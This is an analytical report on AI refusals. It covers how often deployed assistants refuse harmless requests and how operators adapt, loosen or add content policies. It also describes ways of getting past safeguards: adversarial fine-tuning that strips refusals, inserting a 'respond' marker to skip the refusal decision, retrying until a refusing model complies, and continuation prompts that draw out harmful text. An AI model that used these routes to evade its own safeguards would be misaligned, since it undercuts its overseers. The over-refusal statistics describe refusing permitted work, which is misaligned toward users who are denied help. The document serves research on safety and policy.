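Test sets usually contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless requests, whereas most people who use a homework tutor or a travel planner have no harmful purpose. Even if the error rates are the same, mistaken refusals therefore make up a larger share of all refusals in such products than in testing. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and refuses 90% of the harmful ones and 3% of the rest. It makes 90 correct refusals and 297 mistaken ones (3% of 9,900), so more than three-quarters of its refusals are mistaken.

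With the same model and other shares of harmful requests, the result is very different:

| Harmful requests in 10,000 | Correct refusals | Mistaken refusals | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 300 | 3% |
| 100 | 90 | 297 | 23% |
| 500 | 450 | 285 | 61% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 240 | 88% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 150 | 97% |

In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *h* the refusal rate for harmful requests and *f* the refusal rate for harmless ones, the share of refusals that are correct is

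*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Mistaken refusals outnumber correct ones when *p* is below *f*/(*h* + *f*), about 3.2% here. The last row of the table resembles a balanced test set, where this model would look excellent.

The result also depends on using the right value of *f*. Refusal rates from XSTest or OR-Bench would greatly overstate the problem for most products, because few ordinary requests resemble harmful ones. Suppose that 2% of the 9,900 harmless requests do, and that the model refuses 20% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. It would then make about 49 mistaken refusals, fewer than its 90 correct ones. A service for nurses or security engineers would receive many more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and its operator would need to measure the rate on its own users' requests.

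The Alpaca results are closer to ordinary use and allow a rough worst-case estimate for SafeLM. If pretraining caused the whole five-point difference in helpfulness, SafeLM would fail on about 500 more of the 9,900 harmless requests than a standard model. In return, its pretraining prevented about one harmful answer per 100 harmful requests to the assistant as released, and about 16 per 100 after fine-tuning on school mathematics, though the fine-tuning might also have reduced needless refusals. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the answers contain, since one set of working instructions for a serious crime could do more damage than 500 refusals of minor requests, such as for an itinerary.

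## Adapting a refusing base model to another content policy

Suppose someone asks a model for a list of ethnic slurs so that a forum can block them. A moderation firm would want the whole list, including misspellings and regional variants. The operator of a children's tutor would want the model to decline, but still to explain to a child who heard one of the words at school why it hurts and whom to tell. A clinic's assistant has no reason to compile such a list, but it must record exactly what a patient says an attacker shouted. Users of a novelist's tool would more likely ask for a racist character's dialogue and would have no use for a polite version.

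A base model trained on refusals initially responds the same way for all four. SafeLM's harm rubric gives hate speech the highest score, so its developers would probably have turned a web page of slurs into a dialogue in which someone refuses to provide them. The tutor's operator might be content with a model that refuses such requests, but the moderation firm would have to undo that behavior.

### Resisting accidents and resisting the operator

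Maini and colleagues count it as a strength that SafeLM keeps more of its refusals than a standard model after fine-tuning on school mathematics. That fine-tuning isn't meant to change the content policy. The moderation firm does want to change it, and would train the model on examples in which the assistant supplies slurs on request. An attacker would use data of the same form, pairing requests that the model used to refuse with compliant replies. Training makes those replies more likely regardless of who provides them or why, so pretrained refusals should be about as hard for the firm to remove as for an attacker.

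The firm wants a narrower change than many attackers do. It needs the model to write slurs and abusive sample posts, but would be happy for it to keep refusing to explain how to make a bomb. It would therefore be well served by a model that let operators loosen refusals one subject at a time. But this would not separate honest operators from dishonest ones, because a fraudster also needs only one subject.

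SafeLM complied with more than three-quarters of harmful requests after adversarial fine-tuning, so a determined operator can evidently loosen its refusals. This doesn't show how much more work that takes than with a standard model, and no published study appears to have compared the number of examples needed to loosen a safety-pretrained model and a standard one to the same degree. One reason may be that there are few models to test, since *Beyond Safe Data* describes SafeLM as the only publicly available safety-pretrained model.

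The experiment would take little compute, because the models have only 1.7 billion parameters. Researchers could fine-tune SafeLM and its counterpart trained on raw data on 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples of a moderation firm's work. After each round, they would measure how often each model complies with new moderation requests and with unrelated harmful ones. The extra burden on the operator would be the number of additional examples SafeLM needs to match its counterpart's compliance on moderation requests. Any rise in compliance with the unrelated requests would show how far a legitimate change weakens the rest of the policy.

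### Adding refusals later

Critics of pretrained refusals can argue that a developer who leaves them out lets operators choose whether to have them. An operator who wants refusals can easily add them, whereas one who doesn't want them has to do an unknown amount of work to remove them.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, provide data for the first half of this argument. They fine-tuned four base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary replies plus 0, 100, 200 or 500 refusals from the safety data of Bianchi and colleagues. Ordinary instruction tuning pairs each reply with the request it answers. In a variant they call Response Tuning, they deleted the requests, so the model learned only what an assistant's replies look like. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary replies from Alpaca. The harmful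 requests come from four test sets and the harmless ones from XSTest.

| Refusals added | Harmful refused, instruction tuning | Harmless refused, instruction tuning | Harmful refused, Response Tuning | Harmless refused, Response Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 9% | 39% | 10% |
| 100 | 82% | 22% | 46% | 11% |
| 200 | 88% | 25% | 58% | 15% |
| 500 | 91% | 34% | 62% | 24% |

With instruction tuning, a hundred refusals were enough to more than double the refusal rate for harmful requests. The Response Tuning columns suggest why so few suffice. The response-tuned model learned to refuse many more harmful requests than harmless ones, even though fine-tuning never showed it which requests call for a refusal. An and colleagues conclude that the ability to understand a request and judge how to handle it comes largely from pretraining. The refusals in their data also include the reason for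 refusing, which may help the model match them to the right requests.

The added refusals have drawbacks, however. With the first hundred examples, the model went from refusing 9% of harmless requests to refusing 22%. It also refused 92% of the blunt requests in AdvBench but only 53% of those in HarmBench. Kim and Kim found a similar gap in the Llama model they trained on stock refusals followed by reasons. It complied with 2% of requests in AdvBench, but with 25% in HarmBench and 19% in WildJailbreak, which includes requests worded to get past refusals.

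Adding more refusal examples did not always increase refusals of harmful requests. Mistral 7B, trained on ordinary replies from the Dolly dataset, refused 87% of harmful requests with 100 refusal examples added, 67% with 200 and 87% with 500. An operator who adds refusals therefore has to test the result.

The asymmetry argument also leaves out how well refusals survive further fine-tuning. An and colleagues tested their models before any such fine-tuning, and in the SafeLM experiments, fine-tuning on mathematics wore away refusals added this late. An operator can use a few hundred examples to add refusals that work on the day of release, but nobody has shown that these refusals are as durable as those built in during pretraining are claimed to be.

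### Operators who add nothing

Defenders of pretrained refusals reply that many operators will never add refusals themselves, no matter how easy it is. A company that fine-tunes a base model on its support tickets may not think about requests for malware, which leaves the base model's default as the policy for its customers.

The models trained without added refusals in the experiments by An and colleagues show what such a company might release. Across four base models and three sets of ordinary examples, instruction tuning alone produced assistants that refused 13% to 41% of harmful requests. Adding 100 refusals to the training data raised the range to 55% to 89%. The choice of ordinary data also mattered a good deal, although the data was unrelated to safety. Gemma 2 9B, for example, refused 16% of harmful requests after training on Dolly and 41% after training on LIMA, another general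 collection.

A model that refuses most harmful requests can still do damage with the few it answers, and refusal rates do not measure that damage. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines the replies that fine-tuned models give when they don't refuse. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of ordinary instruction data written by human annotators, GPT-4o-mini answered unsafe test requests with text that included a death threat over voting and a sexual insult. The original model did not behave like this.

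These results are a good reason for some safe default, though not necessarily one from pretraining. A developer could release an assistant with refusals for people who want a finished product and a base model without refusals for everyone else. The company with the support tickets benefits from pretrained refusals only if it builds on the base model, or if its fine-tuning would otherwise weaken the safety training the assistant received after pretraining.

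### Fine-tuning and its side effects

Fine-tuning is the most direct way for an operator to impose a policy, but a change in one kind of refusal can spread to others. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 3 base model to refuse questions it could not answer because they were about events after its training data ended or were unclear about the date. The model then also refused more general-knowledge questions, with its refusal rate on TriviaQA rising from about 0% to about 15%. In unrelated categories, the rate rose from about 40% to 50%. As few as 200 examples had a noticeable effect. The spread stopped when the researchers added one answerable question about a dated event for each refusal.

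A moderation firm might see the reverse when it loosens a model. Training the model to list slurs could also make it more likely to insult people. The firm could guard against this by including abusive requests in the training data that the model should still refuse. Jain and colleagues tested only adding refusals, so it is unclear how well this would work.

Fine-tuning also adapts a model to one policy at a time, so a company that serves a school, a clinic and a crime publisher would need three separate models.

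### Refusals with an adjustable threshold

Jain and colleagues proposed a way to adjust refusals without retraining. During fine-tuning, they placed a special "refuse" marker before every refusal and a "respond" marker before every other reply. When a new request *x* arrives, the model first assigns a probability to each marker. The software then selects the refusal marker if

*P*(refuse | *x*) > *T*

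where the operator chooses the threshold *T* between 0 and 1. If the model gives the slur request a refusal probability of 0.4, a tutor with *T* = 0.1 will decline it and a moderation firm with *T* = 0.8 will answer it.

A single threshold is crude because it affects every kind of refusal, and the moderation firm doesn't want more help with bombs. The researchers therefore trained a version with separate markers for five categories of refusal. Besides unsafe requests, their dataset, CoCoNot, includes incomplete questions, tasks the model can't perform, and questions that treat it as a person. When they lowered the threshold to 0.1 for two categories, correct refusals rose from 85% to 90% in one and from 86% to 94% in the other, while mistaken refusals of similar but answerable questions stayed at about 12%. In the version with a single marker, the same threshold raised mistaken refusals from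 13% to 23%.

Replies did not always match the marker they began with. Of the 323 replies that began with the "respond" marker, 46 (14%) were refusals. The model also answered in 29 (3%) of the 1,048 replies that began with the refusal marker. In many of these, it said it had no opinions and then summarised other people's.

For a base model that already refuses, the more important failure is that the threshold controls only the refusals the model has learned to announce with the marker. In the experiment on questions about dates, no threshold brought the rate of false refusals below about 35%. Jain and colleagues attribute this to refusals the model learned from UltraChat, its general conversation data. They also observed refusals after training on Alpaca, which contains hardly any, so some may have come from the base model. SafeLM learned its refusals from dialogues without a marker, so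 an operator who added markers in post-training might set the threshold to its maximum and still get pretrained refusals.

The marker is also easy to exploit, because someone who can write the start of the model's reply can insert "respond" and skip the model's decision about whether to refuse. A hosted service can prevent this, as Jain and colleagues point out, but anyone with the weights can do it.

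### Policies in plain language

Operators can usually write down their rules more easily than they can express them as probabilities. *Controllable Safety Alignment* describes models trained to follow a safety configuration, which is a written policy placed in the system prompt. One sample, for a game studio, allows slurs, threats, blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs. Another, for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, is stricter than most models' defaults and forbids alcoholic drinks. With this policy, the trained model responded to a request for a story about someone who opens a bar by writing about a woman who serves juice, coffee and tea.

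The training data pair the same request with different policies. The researchers sorted requests into eight categories of risk and generated policies that allowed some categories and forbade others. They then collected several replies to each combination and gave each reply an error score. A reply received a small penalty α for each permitted risk it contained, a medium penalty γ if it failed to address the request, and a large penalty β for each forbidden risk:

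α < γ < β

Under the moderation firm's policy, a list of slurs would get a penalty of α and a refusal a penalty of γ, so the model should learn to give the list. Under the tutor's policy, the list would get a penalty of β, so refusing would be better. The researchers trained on 122,000 pairs of better and worse replies produced this way.

They tested the results on requests that the policies allowed, forbade or partly allowed. A model that correctly refused forbidden requests would not reach 100% in the first column below, because a refusal does not count as helpful.

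| Llama 3.1 8B model, given a written policy | Helpful and within policy | Helpful but against policy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard assistant | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| Assistant with its safety training removed | 15.8% | 34.3% |
| Model with supervised instruction tuning only | 38.3% | 17.9% |
| Standard assistant, trained on policies | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Instruction-tuned model, trained on policies | 47.6% | 6.0% |

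The standard assistant was still too restrictive with the policy in its prompt. For example, when a prosecutor's policy allowed discussion of bias in the choice of victims, the assistant still declined to suggest why an attacker had targeted male students of colour. But removing the safety training mostly produced a model that broke the policy.

In the last two rows, the standard assistant did slightly better after training on policies than the model that started with fewer restrictions. Existing refusals therefore need not prevent an operator from installing a flexible policy. But Llama's developers taught that assistant to refuse mainly in post-training, and the retraining used far more data than a small operator is likely to have. Nobody has repeated the experiment on a model trained to refuse from the start of pretraining.

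Control was also imperfect. Under policies that involved risks left out of training, 42.8% of replies were helpful and within policy, while 8.0% were helpful but violated it. Human judges also found violations in 16 of 200 replies (8.0%) to handwritten requests. A game studio might tolerate that violation rate, but it would be too high for a children's tutor.

The researchers would give the adjustable model only to authorised users, have the provider review every policy, and let end users use only the adapted version. These precautions require a provider who controls access, because if the weights were public, anyone could write a policy that permits everything.

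### Classifiers that read the operator's policy

Some operators leave the model as it is and put their policy in a guard classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models, of 20 and 120 billion parameters, that take a written policy and a text to judge, reason about how the policy applies, and return a verdict. A gaming forum could use them to find posts about cheating, and a shop could use them to find fake reviews. The operator can change the policy by editing its wording, whereas a traditional classifier would need retraining.

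OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports a test in which the classifiers judged each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger classifier was right 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 32.5% for the larger gpt-oss model without the special training. Accuracy on individual policies can be much higher than these figures. For example, a classifier that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time (0.86⁵ ≈ 0.47).

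On OpenAI's older moderation test, both classifiers had an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 is high only if a classifier catches most violations and is usually right when it flags something. On ToxicChat, a set of user requests to an open chatbot, the classifiers scored 79.3% and 79.9%.

OpenAI acknowledges that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform the reasoning models, and that the reasoning models are slow and expensive. For its own services, it uses small classifiers in some areas to select what its internal reasoning classifier examines. Even so, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches.

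A guard classifier can block a reply, but it cannot supply one that the model refused to write. It therefore works for the tutor, whose policy is stricter than the model's default, but not for the moderation firm, whose policy is looser. *Controllable Safety Alignment* tested the standard assistant with an idealised filter, which used the same judge that scored the replies. The filter removed every reply that broke the policy, but the share of helpful replies within the policy stayed at 23.7%. With the same filter, the instruction-tuned model also had no violations, and its share of such replies stayed at 38.3%.

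That result favours a permissive model behind a guard, as long as the guard is very good. When the instruction-tuned model judged its own replies instead, violations fell only from 17.9% to 16.1%. A permissive model with a mediocre guard would let most of the forbidden replies through, while the standard assistant's refusals would have prevented most of them without any guard.

### Arguments for user-set policy

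These tools do not settle who should choose the starting point. Eric Hartford, who makes assistants without built-in refusals, argues in *Uncensored Models* (2023) that people should be able to obtain them. Hartford begins with cultural diversity, arguing that every religious, political and national group should be able to have its own model. Many open models at the time were trained on ChatGPT's replies and so, in Hartford's view, inherited the norms of American popular culture and a progressive political slant.

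This is a good argument against a single universal policy, but it doesn't show that a model without refusals is the best starting point. The publisher that forbids alcohol needs a model that follows its additional rules, and removing the model's existing refusals doesn't teach it those rules. Removing Llama's safety training made it worse at following a written policy.

Hartford's other examples concern legitimate uses. Novels contain murder and torture, adults may want erotic role-play, and someone may wonder how a bomb works without intending to build one. The case for fiction is hard to dispute, but curiosity about bombs is a more difficult case because the model would give the same instructions to a curious reader and a bomber, and usually cannot distinguish them.

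Hartford also argues from ownership that a model on his own computer should do what he asks, as a toaster or a car does. This argument is strongest when the consequences stay with the owner and weaker when they reach other people, such as a grandmother who receives a convincing letter asking for her savings. Hartford holds users responsible for what they do with a model, but holding them responsible afterward does not return the victim's money.

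Finally, Hartford argues that anyone who wants to assemble their own set of values must start from an instruction-following model that has none. The experiments with written policies are evidence against this as a general rule, since the refusing assistant was at least as adaptable as the less restricted one. The claim could still be true of refusals learned in pretraining. Hartford also concedes that popular public chatbots should resist dangerous requests, so the dispute over such products is mainly about who installs the refusals.

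Nous Research, which develops the Hermes models, objects to refusals on similar grounds. In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) write that "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime" for Hermes, their "neutrally-aligned" assistant, whereas commercial models may refuse instructions for moral reasons.

In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced RefusalBench, 166 handwritten prompts covering 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse. A higher score generally means fewer refusals, but they count a refusal as the right answer in three categories: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm.

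| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.6 |

Nous built its largest model on Llama 3.1 405B, so Nous's post-training evidently reduced refusals a great deal. It used about five million examples and 71,616 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200s. Nearly all of that effort went into reasoning and general ability, so these figures are a poor guide to how much data and compute loosening refusals alone would need. Llama's developers are also not known to have used a recipe like SafeLM's.

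The three exceptions make "neutral" a questionable description. Nous decided which requests a model should refuse and which it should answer, and that is a content policy, though its boundaries differ from OpenAI's. An operator may well prefer Nous's boundaries, but it would still be adopting another organisation's policy. The score also combines compliance in 29 categories with refusal in three, so a children's charity cannot tell from the score alone whether the model handles the exceptions reliably.

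Hermes 4 seems unusually easy to steer. When Teknium and colleagues changed the label on the model's turn from "assistant" to "me" and added a suitable system prompt, it often took on a first-person persona with fewer disclaimers. They also report that it stays in character in fiction where other models interrupt with reminders that they are AI. These observations come from a few sample conversations rather than a test with error rates. This flexibility would suit a novelist, but a tutoring company would have to make sure its pupils could not rewrite the system prompt.

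People who set their own content policy may choose to have none. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found a growing number of models on Hugging Face modified to bypass their safeguards. A base model's developer has to decide what the model will refuse before anyone downloads it, without knowing which users will be novelists and which will be fraudsters.

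## Harmful text for classifiers, red-teaming and safety experiments

Some people who want harmful text from a model work on safety. A company that trains a guard classifier needs harmful examples, and a red-teamer needs a model that attempts dangerous tasks. A researcher who tests a new kind of safety training needs to start with a model that has had no safety training, or the results won't show what the new training added. Pretrained refusals hinder all this work, but to very different degrees.

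### Writing examples for a classifier

Writing hateful examples by hand can harm the writers' mental health, according to Microsoft Research's *(De)ToxiGen* (2022). In earlier collections, the toxic examples tended to be either too easy, full of slurs and profanity, or too hard, such as inside jokes from hate communities. The harmless examples rarely mentioned minority groups. A classifier trained on such data may flag every mention of a minority and miss insults that contain no slur.

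The Microsoft researchers had a large language model write better examples. They gave it sample statements about a group, either hateful or neutral, and it wrote more in the same style. This method produced the first 260,000 of the 274,000 statements in ToxiGen, a public dataset covering 13 minority groups. The researchers also used an existing classifier to steer the model towards statements that the classifier would get wrong, such as hateful ones it would rate as harmless.

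Human annotators checked about 4,500 statements from each method. With the simpler method, 95.2% of the statements generated from neutral samples were harmless, but only 67.7% of those generated from toxic samples were toxic. With the classifier involved, the share of toxic statements from toxic samples fell to 40.3%, although HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier, misclassified more of the statements (26.4%, compared with 16.8%). Fine-tuning existing moderation tools on ToxiGen significantly improved their results on three human-written datasets.

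About a third of the statements meant to be toxic were therefore unusable as toxic examples, even with the simpler method. A model that tends to avoid harmful text would need more attempts. SafeLM's base model continued 28.8% of harmful openings in a harmful way, compared with 44.1% for its counterpart trained on raw data. At those rates, collecting 1,000 harmful continuations would take about 3,500 attempts instead of 2,300, which adds little computing. A more serious problem is that the harmful text a refusing model does produce may be milder or more repetitive, which would leave the classifier poorly trained to detect the worst material. No published study appears to have measured this.

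### Open models as generators

*ToxiLab* (Hui, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared how well open models generate harmful text. The prompts gave each model a role, a task and a few examples, and asked for hate speech or for political content aimed at public figures. The success rate is the share of the output that was usable as a harmful example.

| Model | Success rate, political | Success rate, hate speech |
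|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 85% or more | 85% or more |
| Vicuna 13B | 70% or more | 85% or more |
| Llama 13B | 85% or more | 10% or less |
| Llama 7B | 65% or more | 10% or less |
| Falcon 7B | 60% or more | 30% or less |
| Bloom 7B | 60% or more | 10% or less |
| Gemma 7B | 50% or more | Refused |

Only Mistral and Vicuna produced both kinds of text at a quality human annotators approved. Hui and colleagues say safety training was the main obstacle, and rewording the prompts helped little.

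However, a low success rate can also mean that the model wrote poor text. Gemma clearly refused. Llama probably had the necessary knowledge, because Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama, succeeded. The researchers attribute Bloom's failures to safety training too, but Bloom is better known as a plain base model and may have followed the prompt badly.

They then fine-tuned Mistral on a mixture of hateful, violent and sexual text and had it generate new examples. To see whether these were useful, they trained a small classifier on real and generated examples together and tested it on 2,500 labelled texts per topic. The table gives the classifier's F1 score (higher is better).

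| Topic | Examples from Mistral, prompts only | Examples from GPT-4, prompts only | Examples from fine-tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.608 | 0.628 | 0.672 |
| Sexual content | 0.534 | 0.591 or 0.628 | 0.835 |
| Violence | 0.700 | 0.649 | 0.713 |
| Self-harm | 0.560 | 0.583 | 0.541 |

The paper gives two different GPT-4 scores for sexual content. It also describes GPT-4 as the strongest generator overall, although the fine-tuned Mistral did better on three of the four topics. Mistral did worse on self-harm, which was not in the fine-tuning mixture. When the researchers added examples written by a GPT model to the mixture, the self-harm score rose to 0.788. Fine-tuning on hate speech alone was less useful, as Mistral's hate-speech examples then produced a score of at most 0.590, slightly below the score with prompts only.

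The fine-tuning used 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless texts and four Nvidia A100 processors, so a company with enough labelled data can get a model that tends to refuse to produce harmful text at modest cost. But many builders lack that data. Hui and colleagues had between 3,000 and 11,000 harmful texts per topic, some of them from company services. A small firm that wants to catch a new form of abuse, or abuse in a language with few labelled examples, may have only a few dozen. It has to rely on prompting a model to write more, so a refusal learned in pretraining would hinder it much more than a large platform.

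### Measuring what a model can do

Suppose a red-teamer sends a model 100 difficult hacking tasks and gets 12 working solutions. The model may be unable to solve the other 88, or it may be able to solve 60 but refuse four out of five requests, which would give the same result (60 × 0.2 = 12). In the second case, someone who removed its refusals would have a model that solves five times as many tasks as it did in the test.

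An attacker might not even have to remove them. If the model declines 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one answer in *k* attempts is

1 − 0.8ᵏ

For ten attempts, this is about 89%, or roughly 54 of the 60 tasks. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model may decline one request every time and another only rarely. Still, a tester who tries each task once can badly underestimate what an attacker would get by retrying.

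With a helpful-only model, which doesn't refuse, evaluators can measure ability directly and test the safeguards separately.

A model can also comply badly, which is harder to notice than a refusal. The forum post *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more* describes a small experiment that asked four assistants to rewrite 100 harmful requests as harmless ones of the same length and technical level. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" led Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse, but its output was incomplete or poor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, completed the task. These models are now old, and one task with one added phrase is weak evidence about safety research in general. But a tester who counted only refusals would have rated Flash as fully cooperative and might have concluded that it lacked the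 skill.

Testers who have the weights can make their own helpful-only model by fine-tuning. Pretrained refusals may not make this much harder, since SafeLM's refusals held up poorly under adversarial fine-tuning. But if the fine-tuned model still fails at some requests, the tester has to work out whether it is refusing, answering below its ability, or lacking the necessary knowledge. Fine-tuning may also have damaged some of the abilities being tested.

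### Safety research that depends on unsafe models

In the Tsinghua study of safety verdicts, researchers needed harmful text to test whether their model could recognise unsafe answers, because most of the public test sets they used contained only requests. According to *Beyond Safe Data*, they turned each request into the opening of a text and had the base version of Qwen2-72B continue it, specifically to get around the model's safeguards.

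In the resulting test, a model that had learned to give verdicts only in post-training caught 80.35% of unsafe answers, while one that had practised since pretraining caught 91.22%. This difference was one of the study's main findings, and measuring it required a supply of unsafe answers.

Phrasing the requests as openings for the model to continue probably mattered, because a Qwen base model refused nearly all direct requests in a separate test. Using a model that refuses more often could also distort a classifier's test results without anyone noticing. If the model continues an opening about forgery with a warning, and the tester labels every continuation as unsafe, then when the classifier correctly labels the warning safe, the test counts it as an error.

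For *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), Yuan and colleagues needed harmful answers as training data. They had noticed that when assistants refuse, they almost always do so within the first few words. Across 800 requests using six kinds of attack, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused within its first five tokens 478 times and later only twice. Once an attacker gets the model past those first words, it tends to keep answering.

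Their remedy, Decoupled Refusal Training, teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. The researchers cut such an answer off at a random point and train the model to continue with a refusal. They also train it to predict the word "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer. The model is never trained to predict the harmful words, so it doesn't learn to write them. The method requires a harmful answer to every training request. The team took 3,000 requests from BeaverTails and generated the safe replies with GPT-3.5 and the harmful ones with a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct that they had fine-tuned to comply.

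After ordinary safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, the six attacks succeeded 70.6% of the time on average. After the new training, they succeeded 8.8% of the time, and helpfulness scores hardly changed.

This experiment can support either side of the dispute. The researchers needed a model without working refusals to build a better defence, but they made it themselves from a model that had refusals. They could probably have done the same with a safety-pretrained model. A developer can reasonably argue that such refusals delay a competent research team without stopping it. The delay is likely to be longer for a student who has no harmful training data or has never fine-tuned a model.

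### A clean starting point

Yuan and colleagues ran their main experiments on base models to exclude the effect of other people's instruction data. When they also applied their method to Meta's finished assistant, Llama 3 70B Instruct, the success rate of attacks on it fell from 34.9% to 2.2%. That made it the safest model in the study, but the 2.2% reflects Meta's safety training as well as theirs. The drop of about 33 points is also much smaller than their method's 62-point advantage over ordinary safety training on the base model, so testing only the assistant would have given a poor idea of what the method could do by itself.

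Base models are an imperfect control because many of them, including the smaller Llama 3 model, already refuse some harmful requests. Researchers can still compare two training methods by starting both from the same base model. Its existing refusals then affect both results, so the difference between them comes from the methods.

Refusals cause more trouble when they leave little room for improvement. Suppose a new method halves the number of successful attacks in a test of 200 harmful requests. If 120 attacks succeed after ordinary training and 60 with the new method, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 9 points either way. If the base model's own refusals have already reduced those numbers to 12 and 6, the difference is 3 points, plus or minus about 4. The method still halves successful attacks, but researchers would need a much larger test to distinguish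 its effect from chance.

A new method might also work only because it strengthens refusals that the base model already has. To find out, its inventors would need at least one base model without added refusals, such as Arcee AI's TrueBase checkpoint.

### Exposure to toxic text

A developer decides separately whether to teach a model to refuse and whether to train it on toxic text. People who build classifiers may care more about the second decision.

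| | Toxic text in the training data | Little toxic text in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusals added** | Can recognise hate speech, but often declines to write it | Often declines to write it, and may recognise it less well |
| **No refusals added** | Can recognise it and will write it | Will try to write it, but may do so unconvincingly |

Meta chose to keep toxic text in Llama 2's training data. Touvron and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama 2* that the company excluded certain sites with a lot of personal information about private individuals but did no other filtering of its datasets. This was partly to make the model more useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, and partly because aggressive filtering can accidentally remove text about some demographic groups. The researchers also expected the model to need fewer examples in later safety training. A classifier rated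 about 0.2% of the English documents it checked as probably toxic.

Llama 2's base models did not produce less toxic text than comparable models, and Touvron and colleagues suspected that the light filtering was responsible. They warned against deploying the models without significant safety training.

Later experiments support Meta's reasoning about hate speech. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. For the toxicity experiments, they scored documents with Perspective API, an online service that rates text for insults, threats and profanity, and removed those above various thresholds. They then fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic language and tested it on several datasets, including ToxiGen.

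The models trained on the most heavily filtered data generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxic text. A model whose developers had instead removed the *least* toxic documents was the best at recognising it on every test collection. Fine-tuning evidently did not make up for what the filtered models had missed in pretraining. Filtering also lowered scores on unrelated questions, by 2.7% on average with the strictest filter. That filter removed 39% of the data, so the loss may be due partly to having less training text.

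The two effects are hard to separate. Books, for example, contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources but were also well written. Leaving them out of another training collection reduced a measure of toxic output by 6.2%, but also reduced the ability to recognise toxicity by 1.3% and average scores on unrelated questions by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues trained only one model on each selection because training was expensive, so small differences between selections are uncertain.

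Whether filtering erases particular groups depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages and counted the mentions of well-known people that each removed. A list of forbidden words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, compared with 3.0% and 1.6% for women and men the researchers classed as post-colonial. Perspective API removed only about 0.1% of each group. Filters that keep text resembling Wikipedia or popular web links removed far more and affected men more than women. Meta's concern was therefore justified for crude word lists, but it is a weaker argument against toxicity filters in general.

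### Toxic data and later safety training

Meta's third reason, that exposure to harmful text makes later safety training easier, is the most relevant to base models with built-in refusals. Touvron and colleagues say they observed this. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*.

Their explanation concerns how a model represents toxicity internally. As with the refusal direction, researchers can treat a concept as a direction in the space of the model's internal states. A model has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept *i* with its nearest neighbour as

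*E*ᵢ = max |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

where each **v** is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means that the concept is separate from all others, and 1 means that it coincides with another. If toxicity overlaps with, say, ordinary talk about religion, suppressing one will damage the other. In a tiny artificial model, concepts that were rare in the training data overlapped more, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap.

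The researchers then trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text. To each version's training data they added a different amount of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, ranging from 0% to 25% of the total. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity. The next table compares the clean version with the one trained on 10% 4chan text, using toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from the toxicity direction while it generates text.

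| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Polite instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on better and worse replies | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
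| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Before any treatment to reduce toxicity, the model that had learned from 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic after each treatment. The advantage was small with ordinary fine-tuning and large with training on pairs of better and worse replies. Steering became less effective when 4chan made up more than 10% of the data.

The side effects of steering differed more between the two models than the table shows. Weak steering hardly affected how well either model predicted ordinary text, but strong steering harmed the 4chan model's predictions more than the clean model's. Li and colleagues also report that the 4chan model resisted GCG attacks better under strong steering, with a success rate of 38.5% compared with 46%, but with 200 test requests, that difference could easily be due to chance.

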